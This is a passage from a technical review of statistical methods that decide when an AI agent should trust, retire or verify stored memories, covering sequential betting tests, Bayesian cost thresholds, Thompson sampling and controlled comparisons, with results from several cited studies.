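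The error rate in the worked example is below the allowed 5%. A memory that is 50% reliable has about a 3.7% chance of ever earning trust, because the score usually passes the limit by some margin instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the limit by committing to a maximum number of observations in advance. For example, if the owner ends the test after 20 uses, the limit can drop from 2.996 to 2.82. Six straight successes then earn trust instead of seven, and the error rate is 4.5%. With the lower limit, continuing past 20 uses could eventually push the error rate above 5%.

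### Testing in the background

The 50% baseline in the worked example is arbitrary. The owner wants to know whether trusting the memory is better than having the agent work out the answer afresh. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) designed a test of this for memories that replace a chain of reasoning steps with a one-step answer. While a memory is on probation, the agent still reasons through each query, and the system records the memory's answer in the background. A verifier then checks both answers on a random sample of these queries.

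Each checked pair gets a utility, which is the number of steps the memory saved plus $L$ times the correctness it gained. $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer, measured in steps. Suppose fresh reasoning takes three steps, the memory takes one, and a wrong answer costs 60 steps. The utility is then

- +2 if both answers are right or both are wrong,
- +62 if only the memory is right,
- −58 if only fresh reasoning is right.

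The system bets that the average utility is positive. It must choose each stake before seeing the result, and it trusts the memory when its wealth reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable error rate. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a memory is never more useful than fresh reasoning, the system will trust it with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee doesn't depend on how accurate fresh reasoning is, or on whether the memory and fresh reasoning tend to fail on the same questions.

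Using the same query for both also speeds up the test when they tend to fail together, because a hard question then counts against both. In one calculation by Zhou and colleagues, each is right 90% of the time. Evidence grows 1.85 times as fast with shared queries as with separate ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 7.56 times as fast if they always fail together.

Even so, the test can be slow for a memory that only saves steps. In the example above, a memory that always matches fresh reasoning gains at most 2/58 of the stake per pair, so the agent would need at least 89 checked pairs to trust it at the 5% level. If the verifier checks one query in ten, that takes about 890 uses. Zhou and colleagues describe a variant that also counts agreement between the answers, since two identical answers must both be right or both be wrong. This works only if the verifier judges the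 final answer alone. In their example, the variant reduces the requirement from at least 584 uses to 59.

### What the certificate achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested their certificate on 18,000 questions that require combining two to four facts from a knowledge base. They edited the facts while five open models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, answered long streams of these questions. With $\delta$ at 5%, the test made no false certifications in 5,779 at-risk periods, where a period runs from one change in the facts to the next.

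This is good evidence that the method works as designed, but weaker evidence of how tight the 5% limit is, because most bad memories in these streams were easy to recognize. Those that simple vote counters trusted fell short of the break-even reliability by a median of 0.68, so few would have come close to passing any reasonable test. The count of zero is also based only on whether the answers themselves were wrong. If an answer also counts as wrong when the system matched the question to the wrong memory, the test trusted a bad memory in 0.26% of at-risk periods, still far below 5%.

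How much the certificate helps depends on what it is compared with. In a setup where the system was notified of every edit and replaced the affected memories, Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, was right 37.9% of the time with fresh reasoning alone. Certified memories raised this to 64.8% with 21% fewer model calls. Two simple vote counters also reached about 61% to 62%, and they used fewer calls than the certificate because they skipped the probation period. The difference in wrongful trust was much larger, with the counters trusting between 284 and 400 bad memories per stream and the certificate almost none.

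In a second experiment, the memories were working programs that the agent could run again. With the certificate, the agent trusted a bad memory in 12 of 946,678 periods under test, compared with about 5% with the counters. But when the researchers measured resource use in model calls, 84% to 86% of the checked pairs were ties, which have a utility of zero and provide no evidence either way. As a result, the share of queries that the system could answer in one step fell from 0.61 to 0.32.

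### When the baseline is an estimate

Zhou and colleagues show that measuring the accuracy of fresh reasoning first, then running Wald's test against that estimate, can fail badly. In their example, fresh reasoning is right 90% of the time, and a memory breaks even at 85% because it saves steps. The system estimates the 90% figure from a limited number of runs, uses the estimate as the "good" rate, and subtracts 0.05 to get the "bad" rate. The table shows how often the system then trusts a memory that is exactly at break-even, when the target is 5%.

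| Runs used to estimate the baseline | Actual error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 8% |

With 20 runs, fresh reasoning has a 32% chance of getting 17 or fewer right, which puts its estimated success rate at 85% or lower. The memory's true reliability then equals or exceeds the "good" rate, so the memory's score tends to rise until the system trusts it. More results from the memory only make that outcome more certain, because the error is in the baseline.

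The problem mainly affects memories close to break-even. In the question streams, the agent trusted 0.32% of the bad memories it encountered when it used the test with an estimated baseline, and 0.017% when it used the betting test. Both rates are well under 5%, although the first is about 19 times the second.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem by calibrating the threshold. It applies sequential tests to individual agent runs to stop those heading for a wrong answer. After each step, a verifier scores the run so far. E-valuator converts these scores into an estimated likelihood ratio of failure to success and raises an alarm if the ratio gets too high. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the usual threshold of $1/\alpha$ isn't reliable. E-valuator instead takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest ratio each reached, and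 sets the threshold so that few such runs would exceed it.

The test on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs. E-valuator raised false alarms in 31% and caught 78% of the failing runs. A variant of the $1/\alpha$ limit caught 84%, but its false alarm rate was 41%, slightly above the maximum. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens.

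An owner could calibrate a rule for memories in the same way, by recording the worst score that each known good memory ever reached. This needs a fair number of good memories. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues use, a 5% error rate requires at least 116 successful examples, and with fewer their procedure never raises an alarm.

### One memory, one period or the whole store

In the worked example, the 5% error rate is the chance that the agent will ever trust a particular bad memory. But an agent may write a replacement whenever a memory fails to qualify. If it tests 20 bad candidates for the same job, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

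Zhou and colleagues therefore apply the limit to each period between changes in the facts, however many candidates the agent tries. Their system starts a new test whenever it receives notice of a change, so that a memory can't earn trust with results from before the change. Each later test for the same job gets a smaller share of the allowed error. The $j$-th test has an error rate of

$$\delta_j = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 j^2},$$

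and these add up to $\delta$ even if the tests never end. At the success rates in the worked example, a perfect record would need 8 uses to pass the first test, 11 to pass the second and 18 to pass the tenth. The guarantee depends on notice of every relevant change, including changes in the accuracy of fresh reasoning.

Errors also add up across the store. Suppose it contains 1,000 healthy memories that are each 80% reliable, and the system tests each one for retirement with a 5% error rate. The scoring is reversed here, so a failure adds 0.916 to a memory's score, a success subtracts 0.470, and the system retires the memory when its score reaches 2.996. On average, the system will wrongly retire up to 50 healthy memories, even though each test stays within its 5% error rate.

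The simplest fix is to divide the 5% by 1,000, which keeps the chance of losing even one healthy memory at or below 5%. The limit rises from 2.996 to 9.90, so a memory that has become 50% reliable takes about 44 uses to retire instead of 13. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of the error rate, making the rate 1,000 times stricter only slightly more than triples the number of uses, but the agent still uses each bad memory 31 more times.

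Most owners can probably accept a few wrong retirements if most are right. False discovery rate control limits the expected share of mistakes among retired memories. A simple version uses betting scores. With $N$ memories in the store and a target share $q$ of mistakes, the system retires the $k$ memories with the highest wealth, where $k$ is the largest number for which each of them has wealth of at least $N/(kq)$.

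This works because a healthy memory has an average wealth of at most 1. If the system wrongly retires memory $i$, its wealth $E_i$ is at least $N/(kq)$, so that mistake's share of the $k$ retirements, $1/k$, is at most $qE_i/N$. The sum of these shares over all the healthy memories is therefore at most $q$ on average.

Suppose the store holds 100 bad memories as well as the 1,000 healthy ones. Testing each separately at 5% could make about a third of all retirements wrong. If the target for that share is 5%, the system can retire 100 memories only if each has a wealth of at least 220, or a score of 5.39. A bad memory would take about 24 uses to reach that score, compared with 13 uses to be retired under separate testing and 44 under the strictest rule.

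This version remains valid when memories share results, as they do whenever the agent retrieves several for one task. But the 5% is an average, so an unlucky run of tasks could still remove several healthy memories that the agent tends to retrieve together.

*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) applies this kind of control to public registries of agent skills, where decisions arrive one at a time and skill authors can resubmit rejected skills. Its test compares an agent's results with and without each skill. On two public benchmarks, 10 such pairs were too few for any betting test to admit a skill. With 18 pairs, the paper's method admitted an average of 2.4 of 87 skills, and there was too little evidence to tell whether the others help. A developer who wants strong guarantees across a large store should expect to leave most memories undecided for a long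 time.

### Who chooses the hypotheses

A common objection to these tests is that someone has to choose the hypotheses, and the choice affects the outcome. The 5% guarantee in the worked example applies only to memories that are at most 50% reliable. A 60% reliable memory has about a 28% chance of eventually being trusted, and this doesn't count as an error. The example's rates could also be badly wrong for hard tasks like those in the *Library Drift* experiments, where a 50% reliable memory could have been well worth keeping.

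Part of the reply is that the hypothesized "bad" rate determines what the guarantee covers, while the "good" rate only affects how quickly the test reaches a decision. A poor guess about the good rate therefore slows the test but doesn't raise the error rate.

Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways the system can also avoid choosing a good rate. In the plug-in method, the gambler estimates the success rate from earlier results and uses it to set the next stake. This doesn't cause the problem with estimated baselines, because the bad rate stays fixed and the estimate affects only the size of the bet. The gambler must never stake everything, or a single failure would end the test for good. In the mixture method, the gambler divides the initial \$1 among many possible good rates and lets each portion grow or shrink separately.

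Suppose the gambler in our example spreads the \$1 evenly over all success rates from 50% to 100%. This adds few uses, if any. A perfect record still needs 7 uses, and a record with one failure needs 11 instead of 10. A memory that is 80% reliable typically needs about 20 uses instead of 16, and one that is 70% reliable needs about 50 instead of 55.

The owner still has to decide what counts as bad. But the value threshold in a fixed-count rule involves the same decision, and with a sequential test at least the error rate is explicit. The paired test of Zhou and colleagues replaces the arbitrary 50% with a comparison to fresh reasoning. A memory then breaks even at a reliability of

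$$r^* = a - \frac{m-1}{L},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of fresh reasoning and $m$ is the number of steps it takes. For Qwen3-8B, whose fresh reasoning was right 37.9% of the time and took 3.26 calls on average, this comes to about 34%. The calculation uses the researchers' assumption that a wrong answer costs as much as 20 average rounds of fresh reasoning. An owner who thought it cost only twice as much would set the break-even point at about 3%.

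## The case for weighing beliefs against the cost of error

The break-even point in the last example moved from 34% to 3% when the assumed harm from a wrong answer changed. Under a Bayesian rule, the system accounts for that harm directly. It estimates the probability that a memory is bad, then weighs the harm of keeping a bad memory against the harm of losing a good one.

### Updating a belief

The system can represent its belief about a memory with a beta distribution, the curve over possible success rates mentioned earlier. The curve has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each failure adds 1 to $\beta$, so after $s$ successes and $f$ failures

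$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)\ \to\ \text{Beta}(\alpha+s,\ \beta+f), \qquad \text{average} = \frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+s+f}.$$

The starting values are the prior, the belief before any results come in. A common default is Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) uses this prior. It has the same effect as the imaginary success and failure that Tang and colleagues add to every record.

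| Record | Success rate | Average of the belief | 95% lower credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 use | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 3 in 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 8 in 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 80 in 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The Bayesian average adds two imaginary results to each memory's record, which outweigh one real result but hardly matter next to a hundred. It differs from the raw rate mainly when a memory has been retrieved fewer than about ten times. In Simsek's first experiment, the Bayesian average ranked memories exactly as well as the raw rate after 10,000 episodes.

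In *Bayesian-Agent*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked out when the posterior average is more accurate than the raw success rate. After five uses of a memory that succeeds 70% of the time, the typical error is 0.16 for the average and 0.20 for the raw rate. For a memory that succeeds 95% of the time, the average has the larger error, 0.15 compared with 0.10, because the prior pulls the estimate too far toward one half. With a uniform prior and plenty of data, the average has the smaller expected squared error when the true rate is between about 15% and 85%.

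Using the average instead of the raw rate doesn't prevent hasty retirement, so any protection has to come from the width of the curve. With a uniform prior, the average is below 0.5 exactly when failures outnumber successes, so a rule that retires memories below 0.5 makes the same decisions with either number. After a single failure, the average is 0.33, which is also below Simsek's threshold of 0.40.

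A lower credible bound accounts for that width. Given the prior and the results so far, the memory's true success rate is above this bound with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An upper bound is set so that the true rate is below it with the same probability. A memory with 5 successes in 100 uses and a memory the agent has never used both have lower bounds near zero (0.03 and 0.05), but their upper bounds are 0.10 and 0.95. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) describes this as the difference between low utility and unknown utility. A cautious system would trust a memory when its lower bound is high and retire it when its upper bound is low.

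### Thompson sampling

Ranking memories by their lower bounds favors well-tested ones. If the agent retrieves only the top few, a new memory may never collect the results it needs to move up. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in systems that rank memories by a single learned score.

Thompson sampling adds randomness in proportion to uncertainty. For each candidate memory, the system draws a random success rate from its belief about that memory, then retrieves the memories with the highest draws. Suppose one memory has 80 successes in 100 uses and a rival is new. The new memory gets the higher draw about 21% of the time. If it fails once, this drops to 4.4%, and after a second failure to 1%. The system gradually stops using the new memory but never suppresses it, so it can still recover.

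Thompson sampling explores selectively. In a three-option example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), it picks the options about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time. It ignores the second option because more results for it wouldn't help find the best one. But every exploratory retrieval happens on a real task, so the method suits agents whose failures do little harm.

The system in *Memory as Belief* (October 2026) uses Thompson sampling with beliefs that depend on the task. A 7-billion-parameter model reads the current task and a candidate memory, then predicts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for that pair. The system draws a utility for each of six candidates and combines it with text similarity, raising the weight on the draws from 10% to 50% as it works through the tasks. It keeps up to three memories. Afterward, it reruns the task, leaving out one memory at a time to judge what each contributed,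 and trains the model on the results.

The researchers tested it on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, philosophy, mixed expert questions and coding. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it averaged 53.4%, compared with 49.5% for the best competing memory system and 48.2% without memory. With Gemini-2.5-Flash the figures were 54.6%, 52.1% and 48.6%.

It's hard to say how much Thompson sampling contributed to these gains. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the researchers selected memories by similarity alone, so the learned beliefs probably help. But none of the reported comparisons replaces random draws from the beliefs with their averages. The system also generates three attempts per task and uses a judge to pick one. Three rivals still scored lower on both benchmarks tested when the researchers gave them three attempts too.

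### The cost rule

Retrieval only needs a ranking, while suppression needs a cutoff. Let $q$ be the probability that a memory is bad, $c$ the cost of losing a good memory and $k$ the cost of keeping a bad one. Suppressing the memory is a mistake only if it is good, so the expected cost is $(1-q)c$. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is bad, so the expected cost is $qk$. Suppression is cheaper when $qk > (1-q)c$, which rearranges to

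$$q > \frac{c}{c+k}.$$

Doctors have a similar rule for deciding whether to treat a patient when the diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* explains how Pauker and Kassirer derived it by finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility.

Suppose the prior is uniform, "bad" means a success rate below 0.5, and the agent has seen only failures. The probability that the memory is bad is then

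$$q = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{f+1},$$

or 75% after one failure, 94% after three and 99.2% after six. The table shows how many failures are enough to suppress a memory, and how often the rule would ever suppress one that succeeds 70% of the time if the system checks after every use.

| Cost of losing a good memory : keeping a bad one | Required probability that it is bad | Failures needed, no successes | With 1 success | With 2 successes | Ever suppresses a 70% memory |
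|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | above 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| 9 : 1 | above 90% | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4% |
| 99 : 1 | above 99% | 6 | 9 | 11 | 0.1% |

The costs of error and the prior determine the minimum count. The count also depends on the memory's record, since each success raises the number of failures the system needs before it acts. Choosing a credible bound amounts to choosing costs, because a memory's 90% upper bound is below 0.5 exactly when the probability that the memory is bad exceeds 90%.

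The harm from wrongly keeping or suppressing a memory depends on whether the system can revisit the decision. Suppose the agent will need the memory 50 more times, and that a good memory prevents one failure in every five uses while a bad one causes one in every five. If the decision is final, either mistake causes 10 extra failures, a ratio of 1 to 1. But a system that keeps a memory can usually reconsider later. If one more use would settle the question, keeping a bad memory would cause only 0.2 failures on average, while suppressing a good one would still cause 10, a ratio of 50 to 1. The realistic ratio is somewhere between these, which means suppressing a memory after between one and five straight failures. If suppression is easy to reverse, wrongly suppressing a good memory does less harm, so the system can act sooner.

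### Does this remove the manual threshold?

Simsek suggests that a Bayesian version of Memory Worth would quantify uncertainty "without a manual threshold". Nobody would have to choose a minimum count directly, but the method would still need a prior, a definition of "bad" and a cost ratio, which together determine the count.

The Bayesian version makes decisions more consistent. Simsek's experimental settings lead to two decisions that no single ratio of harms can justify. They retire a memory with 3 successes in 10 retrievals. With a uniform prior, the probability that its success rate is below 0.5 is 89%, so retiring it makes sense only if losing a good memory does less than about 8 times as much harm as keeping a bad one. They also protect a memory that has failed nine times out of nine, because it hasn't reached ten retrievals. That makes sense only if losing a good memory does more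 than 1,000 times as much harm as keeping a bad one.

In practice, several systems with Bayesian features still have hand-set minimums:

- Wu and colleagues' Bayesian-Agent retires a skill when $\beta$ is at least 4, which takes three failures from the default prior, and its estimated success rate is below 0.45. A skill with 2 successes and 3 failures qualifies, although the probability that its true rate is below 0.5 is only 66%.
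- *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes a system that removes possible links between tools based on the probability that each is viable, but only after a minimum number of trials.
- TrackRL, the system in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, removes a skill as harmful only if the upper confidence bound on its effect is below zero, and also requires a minimum number of comparisons.

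TrackRL needs its minimum number of comparisons because it estimates uncertainty from how much a skill's comparisons differ from each other. If the first two happen to agree, the estimated uncertainty is zero, and without the minimum TrackRL could remove a useful skill after two unlucky comparisons. A beta distribution avoids this problem because it stays wide after two results, even when they agree.

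Wu and colleagues also tested whether the Bayesian approach improves results. On 40 financial reasoning tasks, their own agent solved 28 with each of two models when it managed skills with Bayesian estimates, but 15 and 18 when it used raw success rates. Most of this gap comes from the raw-rate version's poor results, since the same agent solved 25 and 26 tasks without updating its skills at all. The raw-rate runs often ended before producing a valid output. With a different agent, the two methods tied at 21 tasks with one model, and the Bayesian version led 26 to 23 with the other.

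### The same memory with different stakes

The cost rule gives one verdict per memory, but the cost of an error often depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. Nothing has contradicted it since. If the agent is sending routine printed documents, checking the address costs more than an occasional mistake. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first and not ship if it can't.

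They call this action-conditioned verification. The agent can proceed, verify or abstain, and higher stakes can change which it should choose for the same memory. Suppose the address has a 20% chance of being wrong, a check costs \$1 and is right 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs \$10. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Ship without checking | Check, then decide | Decline |
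|---|---|---|---|
| \$5 | **\$1.00** | \$2.00 | \$10.00 |
| \$100 | \$20.00 | **\$5.60** | \$10.00 |
| \$1,000 | \$200.00 | \$11.00 | **\$10.00** |

For the \$100 item, the check confirms the address 74% of the time. The chance of an error then falls to 2.7%, and the agent ships. If the check doesn't confirm the address, the chance of an error rises to 69%, and the agent declines. With these numbers, checking is the best option for losses between \$20 and \$320.

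The value of information is how much a check lowers the expected cost of the best decision. For the \$100 item it is \$5.40, well above the \$1 fee. For the \$5 parcel it is zero, because the agent would ship even after a bad result. It is also zero for the \$1,000 item, because shipping after a good result still carries an expected loss of \$27, while declining costs only \$10. A perfect check that cost less than \$8 would be worth buying at any higher stakes too.

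A check is useful only because its result can change the decision. Averaged over both possible results, the chance of an error is still 20%, so a system that scored checks by how much they reduce the risk of shipping would never run one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the same principle to tuberculosis, where a further test is useful only if it could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two thresholds and says testing is worthwhile only between them.

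### What the verification experiments found

Wang and colleagues built a gate called AMV-Guard that sits between an agent's plan and its actions. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, the gate does the following:

1. It lists the remembered facts the action depends on, using a language model and the rules of the tool.
2. It estimates the probability that each fact is wrong from features such as its age, its source and any conflicting evidence.
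3. It buys the check with the highest value of information, updates its estimates and repeats. If no single check is worthwhile, it considers pairs.
4. It lets the action proceed, abstains, or returns the plan to the agent if a check shows that a required fact is wrong.

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for tasks such as sending messages and changing phone settings. In each case, the agent stored facts during an earlier session. The researchers then usually changed the environment, the available checks or the recorded trust in a fact without telling the agent. They used 2,240 cases for training, 640 for development and 640 for testing, and ran the test cases three times with different random results from the checks. The harm and coverage figures exclude 40 test cases in which the agent's original action was wrong for other reasons.

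| Policy | Harmful actions passed | Average cost of checks | Coverage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% |
| Always verify | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| Static choice of checks | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent carried out an approved action. AMV-Guard's gate passed all the safe actions, and its coverage looks low because two thirds of the original actions were harmful. The policy of always verifying led to more harm because some checks were unreliable and the policy had no rule for declining to act when the remaining risk was too high.

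The absence of harmful actions is encouraging, but only about 400 of the test cases started with a harmful action. Even if these cases were independent, a true failure rate of up to about 0.7% would be consistent with seeing no failures. Some actions also caused harm for reasons outside the gate's control, such as planning errors. With these included, the overall rate of harm was 7.03%, slightly higher than the 6.82% under the static policy.

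The 34% saving in checks comes from choosing each check based on the last result, not from considering the stakes, since the static policy received the same estimates. To test the effect of the stakes, Wang and colleagues kept the actions and memories fixed and changed only the size of the loss. The gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. A version that ignored the stakes passed harmful actions in 64.2% of cases at both medium and high losses. The gate passed none at high losses, but at medium losses it passed them in the same 64.2% of cases.

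Two other models also needed fewer checks with AMV-Guard, but one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed fewer tasks. Its success rate fell from 74.79% with the static policy to 70.16%, and its coverage from 45.31% to 39.63%.

The results were weaker on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The researchers transferred only the decision rule and recalibrated it, with one combined check for each action. The average cost of checks fell from 2.655 under the static policy to 2.090, harmful actions passed fell from 8.42% to 7.89%, and task success fell from 30.5% to 28.0%. With only 100 tasks, the differences in harm and task success could easily be due to chance. An agent that always proceeded completed 35.5% of tasks, so the safer agents completed fewer tasks.

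### Guessed costs, wrong priors and overconfident estimates

One objection is that the losses assigned to errors are guesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply them by hand when the environment doesn't provide them. Medicine hasn't solved this problem either. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, there is no consensus on the best way to set the threshold for treatment.

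One reply is that every retirement rule implies a cost ratio, so it's better to choose one deliberately. The suppression rule is also fairly insensitive to that choice. Each extra failure roughly doubles the odds that an untested memory is bad, so a tenfold error in the ratio changes the number of failures needed by only about three. Other settings can be more sensitive. On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard gave identical results when its limit on expected loss was 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5, but at 1 it allowed every action.

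Owners can also estimate the cost of error instead of inventing it. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a way to derive thresholds from clinicians' intuitive weighing of harms, and medical monitoring programs make similar choices explicitly. For agents, *Beyond Gain* measures how much benefit is lost in later use when skills are retired. Wang and colleagues retired 19% to 29% of a skill library and kept 91% to 97% of its measured benefit, compared with 70% to 80% when they retired the same number at random. Because some retired skills still contained useful content, they recommend a high threshold, extra measurement near it and reversible retirement.

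The prior is a more serious problem, because it matters most when there are few results. A uniform prior assumes that half of all memories are bad. In the earlier store, 900 memories succeed 70% of the time and 100 succeed 30% of the time. With a uniform prior and a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the system eventually suppresses all 100 bad memories and about 35 good ones. About 26% of its suppressions are then mistakes, although the rule is supposed to act only when the chance of a mistake is below 10%. If the prior matched the actual store, untested memories would need six straight failures instead of three, and the system would lose only about 6 good memories.

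An owner can therefore estimate the prior from memories with long records. Wu and colleagues' memory agent does this locally. It gives each new memory the average estimated utility of its nearest neighbors, plus extra uncertainty so that the memory still gets tried. The Korean tool-calling system bases its prior on a language model's rating of how feasible a link is. This is riskier because a confident rating can take many results to overturn. With a prior of Beta(7, 3), for instance, the 9 to 1 rule would need ten straight failures. A sequential test has an advantage here because its error guarantee doesn't depend on a prior.

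Beliefs can also be miscalibrated, meaning that facts rated 90% likely are right much less often. When Wang and colleagues gave AMV-Guard the raw confidence scores, it passed harmful actions in 65.83% of cases, almost as many as with no gate. Calibrating the scores against known outcomes reduced this to zero. With only a tenth of the calibration data, the gate passed harmful actions in 3.4% of cases and also blocked 14% of the safe actions. Calibration can't help with a fact that the gate never identifies as relevant. In a separate test, the gate passed no harmful actions with familiar tools, but did so in 8% to 15% of cases with unfamiliar tools or subject areas.

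Overconfidence also arises when a system counts related evidence as independent. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores competing explanations with separate probabilities. After several timeouts, for example, the agent remembers that a service may be down for good or may only be limiting requests. This makes it more likely to try the service again and discover that it works. But the update treats each supporting observation as independent evidence. If an explanation starts at 50% and each timeout has a strength of 0.5, four more timeouts raise it to 97%, even if they all came from the same brief outage.

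Even a well-calibrated belief about a memory's success rate can mislead if the memory comes up only on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds in 20 out of 100 such tasks, the system will correctly be almost certain that the memory's success rate is below 0.5. But if the agent would have succeeded only 10 times without the memory, suppressing it would halve the agent's success rate on those tasks.

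## The case for controlled comparison

The memory at the end of the last section doubled the agent's success rate on hard tasks, but a system that judged it by its record would have suppressed it. Better statistics wouldn't have helped, because the record measured the wrong thing.

Let $b$ be the agent's success rate without a memory, on the tasks where it would normally retrieve that memory, and let $u$ be the difference the memory makes. The success rate in the log is their sum:

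$$p^+ = b + u.$$

Whether the memory is worth keeping depends mainly on $u$. But its record covers only tasks where the agent retrieved it, so the record alone can't show how much of the sum is $b$. Because $b$ depends on how hard the tasks are and what else the agent retrieves, the record can link the memory to successes or failures it didn't cause, which is called confounding.

Collecting more results can make the decision worse. Suppose an agent solves 15% of certain hard tasks by itself and 35% with a memory, and the system retires any memory whose observed success rate is below 40%. If the system judges this memory once, after 10 retrievals, it has a 51% chance of retiring it, even though the memory more than doubles the agent's success rate. If it waits for 100 retrievals, the chance is 83%, and for 1,000 it is over 99.9%, because the memory's true success rate is below 40%.

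To estimate $u$, the system also needs results from comparable tasks without the memory.

### Hard tasks and hitchhikers

Simsek simulated the problem of hard tasks in a second experiment with Memory Worth. The store held 70 general memories, with true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 30 specialist memories, each with a utility of 0.85. The agent used only general memories on easy tasks, which had a base success rate of 78%, and both kinds on hard tasks, which had a base success rate of 28%.

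The rank correlation between Memory Worth and true utility was about −0.33, compared with 0.89 in the first experiment. The specialist memories were better than most general memories but ranked below them, because they appeared only on tasks that usually failed. Retiring the lowest-ranked memories would have removed many of the best ones.

Counting only the results from hard tasks raised the correlation to +0.14. Simsek attributes the remaining gap to the low base rate of hard tasks, but the base rate is the same for all memories once only hard tasks count. Sampling error may be a better explanation, since each memory has little influence on a result. The correction also relied on the simulation to label each task as easy or hard. A real system would have to infer difficulty, for example from the wording of the request or the tools the agent used, and tasks within each group would still vary.

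Simsek's fourth experiment examines memories that the agent retrieves together. An "anchor" memory had a utility of 0.90 and a "hitchhiker" had 0.05. The agent retrieved only the anchor in a fixed share of episodes and both memories in the rest. When that share was zero, both memories scored about 0.49. When it was 10%, the scores were 0.496 and 0.490. Simsek saw a meaningful gap only at about 30% and warns that this figure is specific to the simulator.

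The gap between the two memories' scores grows steadily with the share of separate episodes, with no jump at 30%. If success depends on the average utility of eight memories, as in the first experiment, the agent should succeed in about 49.4% of episodes with the pair and 55% with the anchor alone. The hitchhiker's score stays at 0.494 because the agent never retrieves it alone. The anchor's score is a weighted average of the two rates, so the gap is 0.056 times the share of separate episodes. That gives 0.006 at 10%, as Simsek found, and 0.017 at 30%.

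The system can get much clearer evidence from the same episodes by comparing the anchor's results with and without the hitchhiker, rather than comparing the two scores. The difference between the anchor's results is 0.056 whatever the share of separate episodes. If the agent retrieved the anchor in all 10,000 episodes, and did so without the hitchhiker in 1,000 of them, the standard error would be about 0.017. The difference is more than three times that, so a 10% share would have been enough.

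Simsek found hitchhikers with real text too. In a fifth experiment, with 20 short texts and a standard similarity search, one memory explained how to reverse a list in Python and another described Python lists in general. The general one didn't help with reversing lists, but the search kept retrieving both for the same questions. After 3,000 episodes, each had a score of 0.77, so a rule that trusts memories above 0.60 would have trusted both. (The outcomes came from keyword matching, not from an agent doing the tasks.)

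### When twenty results are worth two

A record can also contain much less evidence than its length suggests. Suppose the outcomes of $n$ traces, which are records of agent runs, each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho],$$

compared with $\sigma^2/n$ if they were independent. The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give the same variance:

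$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Twenty traces with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent traces. A thousand would count as slightly less than 2, because the effective size cannot exceed $1/\rho$. Even at a correlation of 0.1, twenty traces count as only about 7.

Counting the same incident more than once undermines a minimum count. Under the rule "10 retrievals and a success rate below 0.40", a memory that succeeds 70% of the time has a 1.1% chance of retirement. If the ten results are really two incidents counted five times each, the system retires the memory whenever both incidents are failures, and the chance rises to 9%.

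In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) studied a related problem that arises when a system turns claims that recur across agents' traces into memories. Five agents may agree because they all copied one outdated note. The researchers built GovMem, a policy that decides whether to promote a claim to long-term memory, reject it or send it for review. It groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event so they don't count as separate votes. It then looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies.

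In a synthetic test, 59.7% of the memories promoted by counting repetitions were mistakes. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% while still promoting 96% of the sound memories, and it sent 15.1% of all candidates for review. The test favored GovMem because the synthetic traces contained the kinds of dependence it looks for.

The researchers also tested the policy on 120 human-labeled candidates from their own project's traces and reports. In the table, recall is the share of sound memories that each policy promoted without review.

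| Policy | Mistakes among promotions | Recall | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct sources and check scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
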